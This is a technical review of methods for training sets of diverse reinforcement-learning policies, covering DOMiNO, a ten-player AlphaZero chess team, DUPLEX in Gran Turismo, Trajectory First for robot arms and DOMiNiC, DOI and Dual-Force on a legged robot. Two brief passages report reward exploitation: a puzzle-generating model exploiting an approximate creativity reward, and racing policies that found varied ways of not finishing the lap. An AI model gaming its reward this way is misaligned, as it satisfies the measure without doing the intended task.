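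The DOMiNO paper varied ℓ₀ and α together, using the Van der Waals reward and ten policies. The results formed a grid when plotted by return and diversity, so each parameter roughly controlled one of the two. This is the strongest evidence that DOMiNO works as intended, because the experimenters could request a level of diversity and get it. The reward had a similar effect even without a floor on return. With ℓ₀ = 0.25, sets of every size reached a diversity of about 0.25. For large values of ℓ₀, only sets of ten reached the requested diversity without losing return, and larger sets performed worse.

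Another experiment compared four rules for balancing the task against diversity. All four used the same repulsive reward, so only the rule differed. The indicator I is 1 while a policy is below the floor and 0 otherwise.

| Rule | Reward | Settings to choose |
|---|---|---|
| DOMiNO | σ(μ) r + (1 − σ(μ)) r_d | α |
| Fixed weights | c r + (1 − c) r_d | c |
| SMERL | r + c (1 − I) r_d | α and c |
| Reverse SMERL | I r + c r_d | α and c |

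SMERL's rule switches the diversity reward on and off, while the reverse rule adds the extrinsic reward only when return is below the floor. With fixed weights on the two rewards, the sets of policies jumped from high diversity and low return to low diversity and high return, with little in between. The sharp threshold in the worked example would produce the same pattern. DOMiNO moved smoothly along the best trade-offs between diversity and return as α changed.

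SMERL's rule reached the same edge in some settings but not in others. A weight of c = 0.5, tuned for ten policies, gave no diversity with any other set size. DOMiNO's main advantage over SMERL here was therefore that it needed less tuning. The comparison did not test SMERL's original discriminator, which the experiment replaced with DOMiNO's diversity reward.

### Raw and learned features

All these results depend on the choice of features. The main experiments used joint positions and velocities, and policies that differ in their average values of these tend to differ visibly in posture or movement. Pixels would be a much worse choice, because two policies can differ in many pixels without behaving differently in any way that matters.

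Zahavy and colleagues tested whether the features could come from the network itself. They trained one group of agents to be diverse in the raw observations and another to be diverse in an embedding, the output of an inner part of the network. They then measured the diversity of both groups in both the observations and the embedding, with 20 seeds each.

| Diversity measured in | Trained on raw observations | Trained on the embedding |
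|---|---|---|
| Raw observations | 1.21 ± 0.05 | 1.01 ± 0.05 |
| Embedding | 2.14 ± 0.09 | 2.35 ± 0.09 |

Each group was more diverse than the other on the measure it had trained for, but most of the diversity carried over to the other measure. Agents trained on the embedding had 83% of the other group's diversity in raw observations, and agents trained on raw observations had 91% of the other group's diversity in the embedding. This was an easy test for the embedding, though, because the network computed it from observations that already described the joints. Zahavy and colleagues call the experiment a proof of principle and leave learning good features in larger environments to later work.

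### Adapting to a changed body

The main practical test followed SMERL in training policies in one environment and choosing among them in another. The standing and walking tasks each had five kinds of change, four to the physics or the body and a fifth that imitated a motor failure by repeatedly disabling two joints for a short time.

In each changed environment, Zahavy and colleagues ran each of the ten policies for 10 trials and picked the one with the highest return. They ran that policy for another 40 trials and divided its average return by that of a single policy trained only on the task. They repeated the procedure for 20 training seeds. Using new trials for the final score matters because the noisy returns that led to a policy's selection usually overstate its true average.

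DOMiNO performed about as well as the single policy under small changes, and its return was 1.5 to 2 times as high under large ones. Every method lost return as the changes grew, but DOMiNO's return fell more slowly than the others'.

Ten control policies trained only on the task did no better than one policy, even though they had as many trials for selection as the diverse set, so the extra trials alone cannot explain the gain. In SMERL's tests, by contrast, five policies trained without a diversity reward usually beat one. The difference may arise because DOMiNO's policies share a network, so those with the same reward tend to stay similar. Ten separately trained networks might have been a stronger baseline.

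Zahavy and colleagues tuned every method on the unchanged environment rather than on the test. This led them to a weight of c = 0.5 for SMERL's rule, and DOMiNO beat that version. When they later tried other values, SMERL's rule with c = 1 did about as well as DOMiNO. They find this unsurprising, since both methods try to solve the same constrained problem. The experiment is therefore good evidence for keeping a varied set of policies, but weaker evidence for DOMiNO's way of training that set.

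Choosing among ten policies with 10 trials each takes 100 trials, which could be expensive or dangerous on a real machine. About 30 trials, or three per policy, were enough to beat the single policy, and performance levelled off early. None of the policies learned during these trials, so the experiment does not show whether using the same trials to retrain a single policy would work better.

Results were more mixed for a two-legged body in the other simulator, with α = 0.7. Rescaling the width and height of the leg segments by up to 35% hurt DOMiNO's set less than it hurt the baseline. On flat ground with added obstacles, the set helped with stumps and pits, although performance still dropped sharply. On stairs, it made no clear difference.

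### Comparisons with other methods

Zahavy and colleagues say they do not claim to beat earlier methods. They tested SMERL's balancing rule but not the complete SMERL system, and they did not test DvD or Diverse Successive Policies. They defend using a convex method on a non-convex problem by pointing out that people routinely train neural networks the same way. That is a fair reason to try the approach, but the walking results show that the search can miss more varied sets of policies.

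In *Quality-Diversity Actor-Critic*, Grillotti, Faldor and colleagues (2024) report that their method achieved 15% more diverse behaviours and 38% higher performance than baselines including DOMiNO and SMERL on six movement tasks. But their method solves a somewhat different problem. It trains one policy to produce any average feature vector that a user requests, while DOMiNO has to find a small set of distinct behaviours without being told which ones to look for.

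*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), a study of automated testing for an ice-hockey video game, cites a finding by Leon and colleagues that DOMiNO fails to learn diverse behaviours in complex domains. They also found that it can be unstable, because it learns the successor features at the same time as the policies. This instability should be worst in the discounted version, where a network has to predict the features. The main version measures them with running averages, which also lag behind the changing policies. Slowing the averages makes the rewards steadier, but each policy then trains against older estimates of the other policies' features.

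## A team of chess players trained to differ: AlphaZero in 2023

In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) applied DOMiNO's diversity reward, previously used on simulated bodies, to chess. They started from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself. AlphaZero is far stronger than any human, yet it fails on some positions that humans can solve. Zahavy and colleagues asked whether several players with different habits would find solutions that a single player misses.

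### Ten players in one network

AlphaZero's neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability P for each move and a value v, its estimate of the game's result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). A tree search then explores possible continuations. At each position s it follows the move a with the highest Q + U, where Q is the average value found so far after that move and

U = C · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

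N counts visits and C grows slowly during the search, so U is large for moves to which the network assigns a high probability but that the search has rarely tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the result updates Q for every move that led there. One such pass is called a simulation. During training, the network learns to predict the results of its own games and the moves the search chose most often.

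The diverse version, AZ_db, uses one network for ten players. As in DOMiNO, a label in the input selects the player. The features φ describe the board after a move, including which piece stands on which square and whether castling is still allowed. The successor features ψ are the averages of φ over a player's games, so they give the share of time each piece spends on each square.

The diversity reward is DOMiNO's Van der Waals reward, with its target distance ℓ₀. For example, a player that has a knight on f3 more often than its nearest neighbour earns a small reward for every position with a knight there, as long as the two players are closer than ℓ₀. The averages treat each square separately, so they don't show which placements occur together. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) compares models of 16 chess champions with the real players and uses a richer description,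 the distribution of changes from one board to the next.

The network gets a third output, v_d, which predicts future diversity reward. For each new position, the search replaces the value v with λv + (1 − λ)v_d and adds the diversity rewards collected on the way there. A player therefore looks ahead for unusual positions as well as good ones. Only its own moves earn diversity reward. It searches as if the opponent were a copy of itself, so it doesn't use knowledge of which player it faces.

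AZ_db sets no minimum return for its players. Player 0 trains only on the game result, and the other nine train on λr + (1 − λ)r_d, with the same fixed λ. In DOMiNO's experiments, fixed weights tended to produce sets that were either varied or good at the task, but not both. The target distance is meant to prevent this, but nothing in the method would stop a player from losing games to reach it.

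In practice, training the players to differ weakened them very little. In matches against ordinary AlphaZero, each of the ten came out 21 to 30 Elo points ahead, where a 30-point lead means a score of about 54%. The weakest was only 8 Elo points behind player 0.

The players also differed in ways a chess player would recognize. Player 5 preferred to advance the g-pawn and develop a bishop behind it, while player 3 castled late and sometimes on the queen's side. Across 3,233 opening positions, the ten players chose an average of 2.45 different moves per position when each used 400 simulations, as in training. The average was 1.26 with a single simulation and 1.65 with 100,000.

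### Choosing one move from ten

In a puzzle, every player runs its own search and proposes a move. Zahavy and colleagues score the team in two ways. The first, an oracle score they call "max-over-latents", counts a puzzle as solved if any player solves it, but using it to pick a move would require knowing the answer. The second uses a rule that picks a player from the search statistics alone, so it can never exceed the oracle score. They tested four such rules.

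| Rule | Player chosen | Elo gain over AlphaZero in matches |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | the one whose most-visited move has the most visits | 40 |
| Value | the one with the highest estimated value | 40 |
| Lower confidence bound | the one with the highest Q − U | 41 |
| Gap | the one with the lowest value among those close to the highest | 50 |

Subtracting U penalizes a high value that rests on few visits. The gap rule guards against overconfidence, since the player with the highest estimate may simply have made the largest mistake. All four also rely on the players estimating the right goal, which they would not do if the reward were flawed.

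Selecting a player by value or by the lower confidence bound worked better on puzzles than selecting by visits, and the main results use the lower confidence bound. Rules that chose a player before any search, such as by the network's first estimate, did no better than player 0. Switching between players within a single search didn't work well either.

A selection rule can also be learned. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) trained a manager with no chess knowledge of its own to choose between two engines, Maia and Leela. Whenever the engines disagreed, the researchers played the game out from each engine's move and used the results as training data.

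### The puzzle results

Zahavy and colleagues used five sets of puzzles, including the Strategic Test Suite, which has 1,088 positions with graded answers. The Lichess set has 560 multi-move puzzles that the engine Stockfish 15 failed to solve in a short search, chosen from the 20,000 hardest in a database of 3 million. The Challenge set has 15 puzzles designed to defeat engines, and Hard Talkchess has other difficult positions.

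The Penrose set of 53 positions is named after the mathematician Roger Penrose. In his best-known position, Black has a queen, two rooks and three bishops against White's king and four pawns. The queen and rooks are shut in behind locked pawns, and the bishops all move on dark squares. White draws by keeping the king on light squares, but engines tend to judge the position lost for White. Two Penrose positions and their variants make up 29 of the 53 positions, so the set tests fewer separate ideas than its size suggests.

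The table gives the percentage solved with 100 million simulations per position, the most that memory allowed.

| Puzzle set | AlphaZero | Player 0 | Team with selection | Any player | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic Test Suite | 97.0 | 96.8 | 97.2 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Lichess | 93.7 | 96.1 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| Hard Talkchess | 66.0 | 68.4 | 77.6 | 84.2 | 87.6 |
| Challenge | 30.0 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.3 | 51.3 |
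| Penrose | 45.3 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 54.7 | 56.6 |

Zahavy and colleagues state in their abstract that the team solves twice as many challenging puzzles as AlphaZero. The largest ratio in this table is 1.8, on the Challenge set, where the team solved 8 of 15 puzzles against an average of 4.5. That ratio depends on the oracle. With a usable rule, the team solved 6.3, the same as player 0 alone.

Selection helped most on Hard Talkchess, where the team solved 9 percentage points more of the puzzles than player 0. It made no reliable difference on the Penrose set. The oracle solved more puzzles than the selected team, which shows that the players often found solutions that the selection rule did not pick.

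The oracle score is also a weak measure on the Penrose set. A position there counts as solved if the player's estimate of its value, on a scale from 0 to 1, is within 0.25 of the correct value, which is 0, 0.5 or 1. A team of three players that always predicted a loss, a draw and a win respectively would score 100% without evaluating any position, because one of them would always be right. The real team's gain was small, so it was not doing this, but some of the gain could still come from the players' estimates being spread out.

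More search narrowed the team's lead on some sets. With 1 million simulations per position, AlphaZero solved 32% of Hard Talkchess and the team with selection solved 60%, a lead of 28 points, compared with 12 points at 100 million. On Lichess, the team scored 94.3% with 1 million simulations per position, about the same as AlphaZero with 100 million, even though the team's searches together used at most a tenth as many simulations. On the Challenge set, however, the team with selection solved only 18% with 1 million simulations, while AlphaZero solved 29%.

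### Variety or extra attempts

A team of ten gets ten attempts at each puzzle, so it could beat a single player without any useful variety. To control for this, Zahavy and colleagues compared the team with a more homogeneous one, in which player 0 repeated its search with different random seeds. The test used the Lichess puzzles and a smaller version of the system with five players. For the same number of attempts, the diverse team solved more puzzles at every team size and search budget, both with selection and with the oracle, so extra attempts alone do not explain the gain.

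Repeating one player's search is a weak form of variety, so separately trained networks are a stronger baseline. In a second test, Zahavy and colleagues trained three AlphaZero networks from different seeds and treated them as a team. This team also solved more puzzles than its first member, so retraining alone produces some useful variety. Three AZ_db networks did considerably better, but each contains five players, so they had 15 attempts per puzzle to the AlphaZero team's three. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from the diversity reward rather than the extra attempts.

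AZ_db's ten players share the games that AlphaZero would have played by itself, so training them takes about as much compute as training one AlphaZero. Training three AlphaZeros from different seeds takes three times as much. Using the team still takes one search per player. Changing the seed also doesn't reliably produce variety. *PopGen* (2026), a study of cooperative games, trained four policies from different seeds to meet a partner at one of four landmarks, and repeated this five times. Only one group of four covered all the landmarks, and in another group all four policies chose the same one.

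The most direct control would be a team of ten players that share a network but receive no diversity reward. Zahavy and colleagues trained such teams but discuss them only when comparing rules for matching opponents. They tried six rules, ranging from playing only against oneself to playing against a mixture chosen by game theory, and none had a consistent advantage. They suggest that chess is largely transitive, meaning that if one player beats a second and the second beats a third, the first usually beats the third. Elaborate matching is most useful where strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The main system used a game-theoretic rule, a choice they call arbitrary.

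Another ablation removed the diversity reward and v_d from the search after training. The team then gained less from its variety, so part of the effect comes from the search steering players toward unusual positions while they solve a puzzle. The gains on Lichess were largest at 625 simulations, close to the 400 used in training. This may be because players in general vary most at middling strength, or because the diversity reward was computed from games played with 400 simulations, so the players learned to differ under those conditions.

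In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of specialization from that of team size. They trained small language models to imitate individual grandmasters, then merged the five strongest into one network with a learned router that picks two of them at each layer. They also built the same system from models trained on random shares of the grandmasters' games. The system built from imitators of individual grandmasters played better, although both had the same size and training budget.

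The router also chose more decisively, giving its top two models at least half the weight in 99.9% of cases, compared with about 20% for the random versions. The variety comes from imitating people, not from a diversity reward, and the level of play is low. A single illegal move lost the game, and the individual grandmaster models made one in roughly 13% to 22% of their games. Still, the result supports the general claim that members with distinct habits can be more useful than the same number of interchangeable ones.

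### Thirty and fifty Elo

For the matches, grandmaster Matthew Sadler chose 74 opening positions that each gave one side a clear advantage, to reduce draws. AZ_db and AlphaZero played both colours from each position, with 400 simulations per move, which took about a tenth of a second. Zahavy and colleagues averaged the results over 500 random seeds.

Player 0 won by 29.6 Elo. It played alone and had no diversity reward of its own, so the gain must come from training. Zahavy and colleagues attribute the gain to more varied data and opponents, but they did not test which of these mattered or how much of the gain came from the diversity reward.

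Choosing a player for each opening raised the gain to 50.3 Elo, and the oracle reached 60.3. Player 0 was the best overall but not in any single opening. It did well in one line of the Benoni but poorly in the Blumenfeld relative to the other players.

Unlike in the puzzles, the selection method picked a player for each opening based on the players' results in the other 499 games, then scored that player on the remaining one. The 50 Elo gain therefore depends on a long record against the same opponent from the same position, and doesn't show that the method can pick the best player in a new situation.

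The gap rule's lead over the others is also suspicious. The rule picks the lowest-scoring player among those whose average scores are within 0.004 of the best. On fresh games, this should do slightly worse than picking the highest, by less than 3 Elo, yet the gap rule came out 10 Elo ahead. This is probably because of the way single games were held out, so 40 Elo is a safer figure for the selected team. A cleaner test supports the specialization itself. When Zahavy and colleagues chose players using 90 seeds and scored them on 30 others, the team won 59.8% of the points.

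### Blind spots under a correct reward

AlphaZero's reward depends on whether it wins, draws or loses, which is the right objective for chess, so its failures on puzzles do not come from a flawed reward. Zahavy and colleagues showed this by keeping the reward the same and changing the starting positions of training games. Half of the games started from puzzle positions, and AlphaZero was not given the solutions. These experiments used the smaller training setup and 1 million simulations.

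| Training | Challenge set | Penrose set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary games | 11.8% | 3.6% |
| Half the games start from puzzles | 76.5% | 96.2% |
| Also from later positions in the puzzles | 88.2% | 96.2% |
| Also with more random exploration | 94.1% | 96.2% |

The Challenge percentages correspond to 17 puzzles, although the paper reports 15. A final change varied how close the starting positions were to an automatic draw under the 50-move rule, and this raised the score on the Penrose set to 100%.

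The same network design and search could therefore solve nearly all the puzzles once training included them. Before that, AlphaZero's network evaluated Penrose's best-known position as a win for White, and search changed the evaluation to a loss. The correct result is a draw.

AlphaZero generalized poorly to unfamiliar kinds of position. When Zahavy and colleagues trained it on 36 random positions from the Penrose set and tested it on the other 17, it solved 88%. When the 17 test positions were all variants of one Penrose position that it had not trained on, it solved 12%. A varied team can help because its players see different games, so a strange position is less likely to be new to all of them. Some players in AZ_db solved both original Penrose positions without training on them.

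Quanta Magazine's *AI System Beats Chess Puzzles With 'Artificial Brainstorming'* (2023) reported that AlphaZero solved under 4% of the Penrose puzzles while the diverse team solved more than half. Those figures come from different training setups and search budgets. Under matched conditions, AlphaZero solved 45% and the team solved 55%, and the team's figure requires the oracle. Allison Liemhetcharat, a computer scientist who was not part of the project, told Quanta Magazine that a varied team reduces the generalization problem but is unlikely to solve it completely. The results support this, since the team still failed on nearly half of the Penrose and Challenge sets even when any player's answer counted.

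Better training can also reduce blind spots in a single player. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested AlphaZero on Connect Four and Chomp, where every move can be checked against an exact solution. AlphaZero became strong at both games but did not reliably play perfectly. An additional training signal brought it much closer to perfect play, especially in Chomp.

Members of the same group later trained models to compose puzzles instead of solving them. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for positions with a single winning move that an engine finds only after a deeper search. The model could exploit this reward because it only approximates creativity. Filtering the puzzles for variety reduced the exploitation and made training more stable. *Conditional Generation of Creative Chess Puzzles with Diffusion Models* (2026)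 describes a similar trade-off between two training runs. One run produced counter-intuitive puzzles much more often, but their solutions were so similar that the researchers found the other run more useful.

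## Racing cars, robot arms and legged robots

DOMiNO's first tests used simulated bodies that stood or walked, mostly on flat ground. Other groups then applied its approach, which combines a diversity reward with a limit on lost performance, to car racing, robot arms and a four-legged robot. Each group had to change the method, and most of their results come from simulators.

### DUPLEX in a racing game

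In *Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX*, Leon, Riccio and colleagues (2024) trained ten policies to drive fast laps in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. The features were the brake, throttle and steering inputs, the wheel angles and the distances to the edges of the track. Policies therefore counted as different if they handled the car differently or took a different line.

When Leon and colleagues ran DOMiNO on this task, all its policies drove in much the same way, even with α = 0.01, which sets the floor at 1% of the best return. That floor allows almost any driving, so it was probably not the cause. They suspect that multipliers and attractive forces limit variety in tasks where an unusual behaviour needs a lot of exploration before it earns much.

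They also wanted policies that work in many contexts. A context is a short vector describing the task and the physics of the current episode, such as the strength of gravity. DOMiNO's running averages do not suit this setting because each policy would need a separate average for every context, and there can be infinitely many contexts. DOMiNO can instead use a network to predict the successor features, which avoids this problem but is less stable.

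DUPLEX gives the network the context along with the state and the policy's label, and compares policies only within the same context. It also replaces the diversity reward r_d with λχr_d. The first factor, χ, puts the diversity reward on the same scale as the extrinsic reward. It moves slowly towards

(1 − α) · |average extrinsic return / average diversity return|,

so at α = 0.88, the setting for one of the racing experiments, the scaled diversity reward is worth about 12% as much as the extrinsic reward. The second factor reduces the diversity reward for policies that perform badly:

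λ = σ(5(vᵢ − βv̂)/|v̂|).

Here σ is the sigmoid function, vᵢ is the policy's return, v̂ is the return of a policy trained only on the task, and β is a threshold, set to 0.97 for racing. A policy gets 54% of the scaled diversity reward if it matches v̂, 41% if it reaches 90% of v̂, and 9% if it reaches half.

This is a gradual version of SMERL's switch, which turns off the diversity reward completely below a threshold. Leon and colleagues tried a Lagrange multiplier in the racing game, found it unsatisfactory, and kept it only as an option for simpler tasks. In the racing experiments, α therefore sets the size of the diversity reward, and nothing forces a policy to reach α times the best return.

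The racing results show why the threshold matters. With β = 0, a policy that earns nothing still gets half of the scaled diversity reward, and the most varied policies found different ways of not finishing the lap. With β = 0.97, DUPLEX learned policies that were both competitive and varied, and their best lap times differed. Leon and colleagues ran each racing experiment only three times because a run takes at least seven days and uses ten PlayStation 4 consoles. They give lap times only for the most competitive agent from each method, so there is better evidence that DUPLEX can produce varied, fast driving than that it does so reliably.

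### Predicting successor features in unfamiliar physics

In tests with many contexts, DUPLEX uses a network to predict discounted successor features, and Leon and colleagues made two changes to stabilize the predictions. One was to average the predictions of two networks. SAC, the learning algorithm they build on, also trains two networks, but to predict future reward, and it uses the lower prediction because overestimates mislead the policy. In DUPLEX, a policy's successor features need to differ from those of the other policies, not to be large, so an underestimate is as harmful as an overestimate.

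The other change in DUPLEX adds a bonus for randomness, or entropy, to every entry of the predicted feature vector. SAC already includes such a bonus in its predictions of reward. With the bonus in the features too, two policies can visit the same states equally often and still count as different if one acts more randomly.

Leon and colleagues tested these changes on two bodies, Walker and Ant, in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Each context set the strength of gravity and a height limit the body had to stay below or above. The final tests used gravity and height limits outside the training range.

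| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity, both bodies | 6 to 15 | 3 and 24 |
| Height limit to stay below, Walker | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Height limit to stay below, Ant | 0.35 to 0.8 | 0.2 |

Neither DOMiNO nor USFA, an earlier method that predicts successor features for many tasks, learned the training contexts well enough to be included in the final tests. DUPLEX outperformed UVFA, the only remaining baseline, in every unfamiliar setting. DUPLEX's policies also varied more, which is unsurprising because UVFA has no diversity objective.

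USFA learned the training contexts once Leon and colleagues added the entropy bonus to its successor features, so DOMiNO's failure here may have come from poor predictions of successor features rather than from its diversity objective. In a simpler test on Walker, DOMiNO and DUPLEX both used running averages in a single context, and DUPLEX still achieved a better trade-off between return and diversity. This suggests that its way of scaling and limiting the diversity reward helps even when no network has to predict the features. All of DUPLEX's results are in simulation.

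### Why robot arms find only one solution

Legged robots can change their posture gradually, and each small change alters their features. A robot arm has to touch a cube before it can push it. If the features describe only the cube's position, all the policies have the same successor features until one of them moves the cube, so the diversity reward is zero until then.

*Trajectory First* studies this problem in four MuJoCo tasks with simulated robots.

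| Task | Features compared | Policies | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move a rod past six posts | position of the rod | 10 | 0.8 |
| Push a cube as far as possible | position of the cube | 5 | 0.8 |
| Press a button | joint angles, and contact forces on the button | 5 | 0.5 |
| Flip a cube | contact forces between the cube and its surroundings | 5 | 0.5 |

DOMiNO's policies earned high returns on most of these tasks but varied little. In the first task, most of them went around the whole group of posts to avoid collisions. In the button task, policies from the same training run often all pressed the button with the same part of the arm. That part differed between runs, so the arm could press the button in several ways.

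Two successful ways of touching an object usually have many unsuccessful ones between them. A policy that starts to change its method loses return, and the multiplier pushes it back to the method that works. This resembles the trap described earlier, except that the obstacle here is the drop in return, whereas there a policy would have to become identical to its neighbour before it could move farther away.

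### Searching over whole trajectories first

*Trajectory First* searches for varied solutions before training any policies. Its first stage searches over complete sequences of actions, each described by a smooth curve with four or five control points. In the rod task, each action has two numbers, so a curve with five control points describes a whole sequence with ten numbers. A small change to these numbers can send the rod around the other side of a post, whereas random changes to single actions tend to cancel out.

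The evolutionary algorithm CMA-ES maintains a separate group of candidate sequences for each future policy. It tries variations, keeps the best, and learns which combinations of changes tend to help. The score combines the extrinsic reward with the logarithm of the distance to the nearest other sequence, and a Lagrange multiplier balances the two. The distance is measured between sequences at the same time step, so following the same path at a different speed counts as variety.

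A fixed sequence of actions cannot react if the cube starts in a slightly different place. The second stage therefore uses DOMiNO's repulsive reward to train policies that respond to the current state. Half of each training batch comes from the best quarter of the trajectories found in the first stage, and the other half from the policies' recent experience.

In DOMiNO, the estimate of v* can fluctuate with the first policy's return. *Trajectory First* instead uses the highest average return that any policy in the set has achieved so far, so its estimate never falls. This change also improved the returns of plain DOMiNO. Starting the estimate at the best return from the first stage made the results worse, because requiring high returns from the beginning of training left the policies little room to differ.

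Over five seeds, the full method reached 1.5 times the diversity of the strongest baseline, with similar returns. Every method had the same total number of environment steps, including those spent on the search, and the baselines also used the new estimate of v*, so the gain did not come from extra experience or from comparison with a weaker version of DOMiNO. On two of the four tasks, however, α was only 0.5, so a policy could lose half of the best return and still count as near-optimal.

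Two other ways to explore were less successful. Adding noise to the policy's parameters helped in the rod task, but in the button task it caused so many collisions that the policies learned to keep away from the button. The other method trained policies first with DIAYN's discriminator and then with DOMiNO's objective. The discriminator could tell policies apart by how the arm moved through empty space. In the first phase of the cube-pushing task, only one policy moved the cube, and it did so in only one episode.

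The search finds separate solutions, but its trajectories alone were not enough to keep the policies different either. When the second stage trained on them without a diversity reward, the policies became alike again.

A final test greatly increased the penalty for collisions in the button task. DOMiNO's policies stopped touching the box, and their return fell to nearly zero. All the policies that started from the search still pressed the button and earned much more. Pressing the button was therefore still the better choice under the altered reward, but harder to discover. The test shows that the method still works when the reward discourages exploration, which is a different problem from a reward that favours the wrong behaviour.

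### Several floors and a real robot

Cheng, Vlastelica and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Diverse Skills for Local Navigation under Multi-constraint Optimality*, applied a version of DOMiNO to a real robot, Solo12, which has four legs and twelve motorized joints. The robot had six seconds to reach a target behind a box, and the task reward counted only in the last second, so it could choose its own route.

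A single floor on return does not suit this problem. If one reward covers both reaching the target and moving smoothly, a policy can make up for violent movements by reaching the target accurately. Violent movements may work in a simulator but fail on a real robot. Cheng and colleagues therefore split the extrinsic reward into three parts, each with its own floor:

- the task, meaning the final position and direction (α = 0.9);
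- regular movement, with low torques, little tilting and no sudden changes of action (α = 0.8);
- style, such as facing the target and keeping the joints near their usual angles (α = 0.7).

Their method, DOMiNiC, gives each floor its own multiplier, which a sigmoid keeps between 0 and 1. The weight on diversity is one minus the largest of the three multipliers. If the multipliers are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, diversity gets a weight of only 0.1, even if the policy easily meets the first two floors. All policies also train on the extrinsic rewards alone for the first 800 of 2,000 iterations, so each can do the task before it has to differ from the others.

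In simulation, the robot faced a square box 1.4 metres wide and 0.2 metres high. Every policy jumped onto the box and down the other side when the target distance ℓ₀ was small, but some went around it when ℓ₀ was larger. Cheng and colleagues tested combinations of three values for each α and four for ℓ₀, and found that lower floors gave more diversity. The floors were not fully independent, since floors of 0.5 on the task and 0.7 on regular movement were enough to keep style above its own.

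The policies transferred from simulation to the real robot without retraining, and they got past a box 0.18 metres high in visibly different ways, by jumping onto it or by going around it to the left or right. The robot did not have to detect the box, because cameras in the room tracked the robot's position 100 times a second and the software worked out the nearby terrain from the box's known position. Cheng and colleagues describe the routes but give no success rates, so the test shows that varied policies can work on hardware but not how reliably.

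### Learning from recordings with a discriminator

Training DOMiNiC took nearly 400 million simulated steps, which would be impossible to collect on a physical robot. In *Offline Diversity Maximization Under Imitation Constraints*, Vlastelica, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained varied policies from recorded data alone. Their method, DOI (Diverse Offline Imitation), uses a large set of recordings of mixed quality and a smaller set showing the states an expert visits. It does not need the expert's actions or the task reward.

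Without a reward, the method cannot set a floor on return. Each policy instead has to stay close to the expert's state occupancy, d_E:

KL(d‖d_E) = Σ d(s) log(d(s)/d_E(s)) ≤ ε,

where d is the policy's own state occupancy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero if the two are identical and grows as the policy spends more time in states that the expert rarely visits.

This limit and a floor on return can allow very different policies. Suppose an expert in the three-route task goes left 60% of the time, middle 30% and right 10%. A policy that always takes one route has a divergence of 0.51 for left, 1.20 for middle and 2.30 for right, so ε = 1.25 allows the first two. If the expert's shares for left and right were swapped, the same limit would allow the worst route and exclude the best. The limit's usefulness therefore depends on how good the expert is, and it favours the expert's habits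 whether or not they affect the return.

ε can also be hard to set. On one data set from the offline benchmark D4RL, the average score of DOI's policies fell from 98 at ε = 0 to 75 at ε = 0.5 and to below 3 at ε = 1.

DOI uses a discriminator to reward diversity, as SMERL does. Vlastelica and colleagues found that the discriminator tended to collapse and assign every policy the same probability, which makes the diversity reward zero everywhere. Recorded data makes this worse, because the discriminator learns from estimates of where the policies would go. Adding a reward for states where several discriminators give different predictions helped, but its effect could fade quickly.

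On the real Solo12, DOI still produced policies that walked forward at about the expert's speed with the body held low, at medium height or high. The obstacle tests were in simulation. The recordings showed the robot climbing over a 0.2-metre box or going around either side, and the researchers then raised the box to as much as 0.6 metres. A single policy trained to imitate the expert kept trying to climb and got stuck in front of the higher boxes. One of DOI's three policies went around the left side and usually reached the target, while another also got stuck.

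This robustness is useful, but someone has to find out which policy works. These three policies also came from a version of DOI that used fixed, equal weights for imitation and diversity, so the test provides little evidence about the adaptive constraint.

### Dual-Force: estimating diversity from recorded data

Dual-Force, Kolev and colleagues' successor to DOI, replaces the discriminator with DOMiNO's Van der Waals reward, which needs only the policies' successor features. These features are hard to calculate without running the policies.

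The solution is to reweight the recordings. Let d_O(s,a) be the share of the recorded data at a state-action pair, and define the importance ratio η(s,a) = d(s,a)/d_O(s,a), where d(s,a) is now the policy's share at that pair. Then

ψ = Σ d(s,a) φ(s,a) = Σ d_O(s,a) η(s,a) φ(s,a),

so the successor features are a weighted average over the recordings. Suppose the recorded trips in the three-route task are 50% left, 30% middle and 20% right. For the policy (0, 0.8, 0.2), the ratios are 0, 8/3 and 1. Multiplying them by the recorded shares gives back (0, 0.8, 0.2), without a single new trip. If the recordings contained no trips along the right route, no choice of weights could represent this policy.

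In longer tasks the ratios cannot be chosen freely, because the policy has to be able to reach the states it visits. Dual-Force finds them as follows:

1. Train a value function V on the recorded transitions, for the current mixture of diversity and imitation rewards R.
2. For each transition, calculate δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state. A high δ means that the action turned out better than expected.
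3. Make η proportional to exp(δ), scaled so that its average over the data is 1.
4. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving more weight to those with a high η.

The same ratios also show how far each policy is from the expert. A separate classifier learns to distinguish the expert's states from the rest of the recordings, and its output c(s) gives the ratio d_E(s)/d_O(s) as c/(1 − c). Kolev and colleagues then replace the original limit with

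KL(d(s,a)‖d_O(s,a)) − E[log(d_E(s)/d_O(s))] ≤ ε,

where the average E is over the policy's states. They call this a relaxation, but the left-hand side is never smaller than the original divergence, so a policy that meets the new limit also meets the old one. The first term compares actions as well as states, which discourages policies from acting in ways that are rare in the recordings. DOI had compared each policy's actions with those of one reconstructed expert, a restriction that Dual-Force drops.

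### A code for each reward

A changing diversity reward is especially problematic with recorded data, because the value function V takes only one small training step before its target changes again. Errors in V then cause errors in the ratios, which distort the next diversity reward.

Dual-Force deals with this through functional reward encoding. Before the main training, a network learns to compress a sample of states and their rewards into a short code from which it can predict the rewards of other states. It is trained on 87 kinds of reward function, 60 random and 27 from simple human designs. The value function and policy then receive the code as an extra input. The code changes when the reward does, so the networks can treat the new reward as a different task instead of one that contradicts the old reward.

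Saving the codes makes it possible to recall earlier policies. In these experiments, Dual-Force trains only three occupancies at a time, but each iteration adds new codes, so the number of available behaviours grows during training. However, a code does not store the network's parameters, so later training can change how the policy behaves when given an old code.

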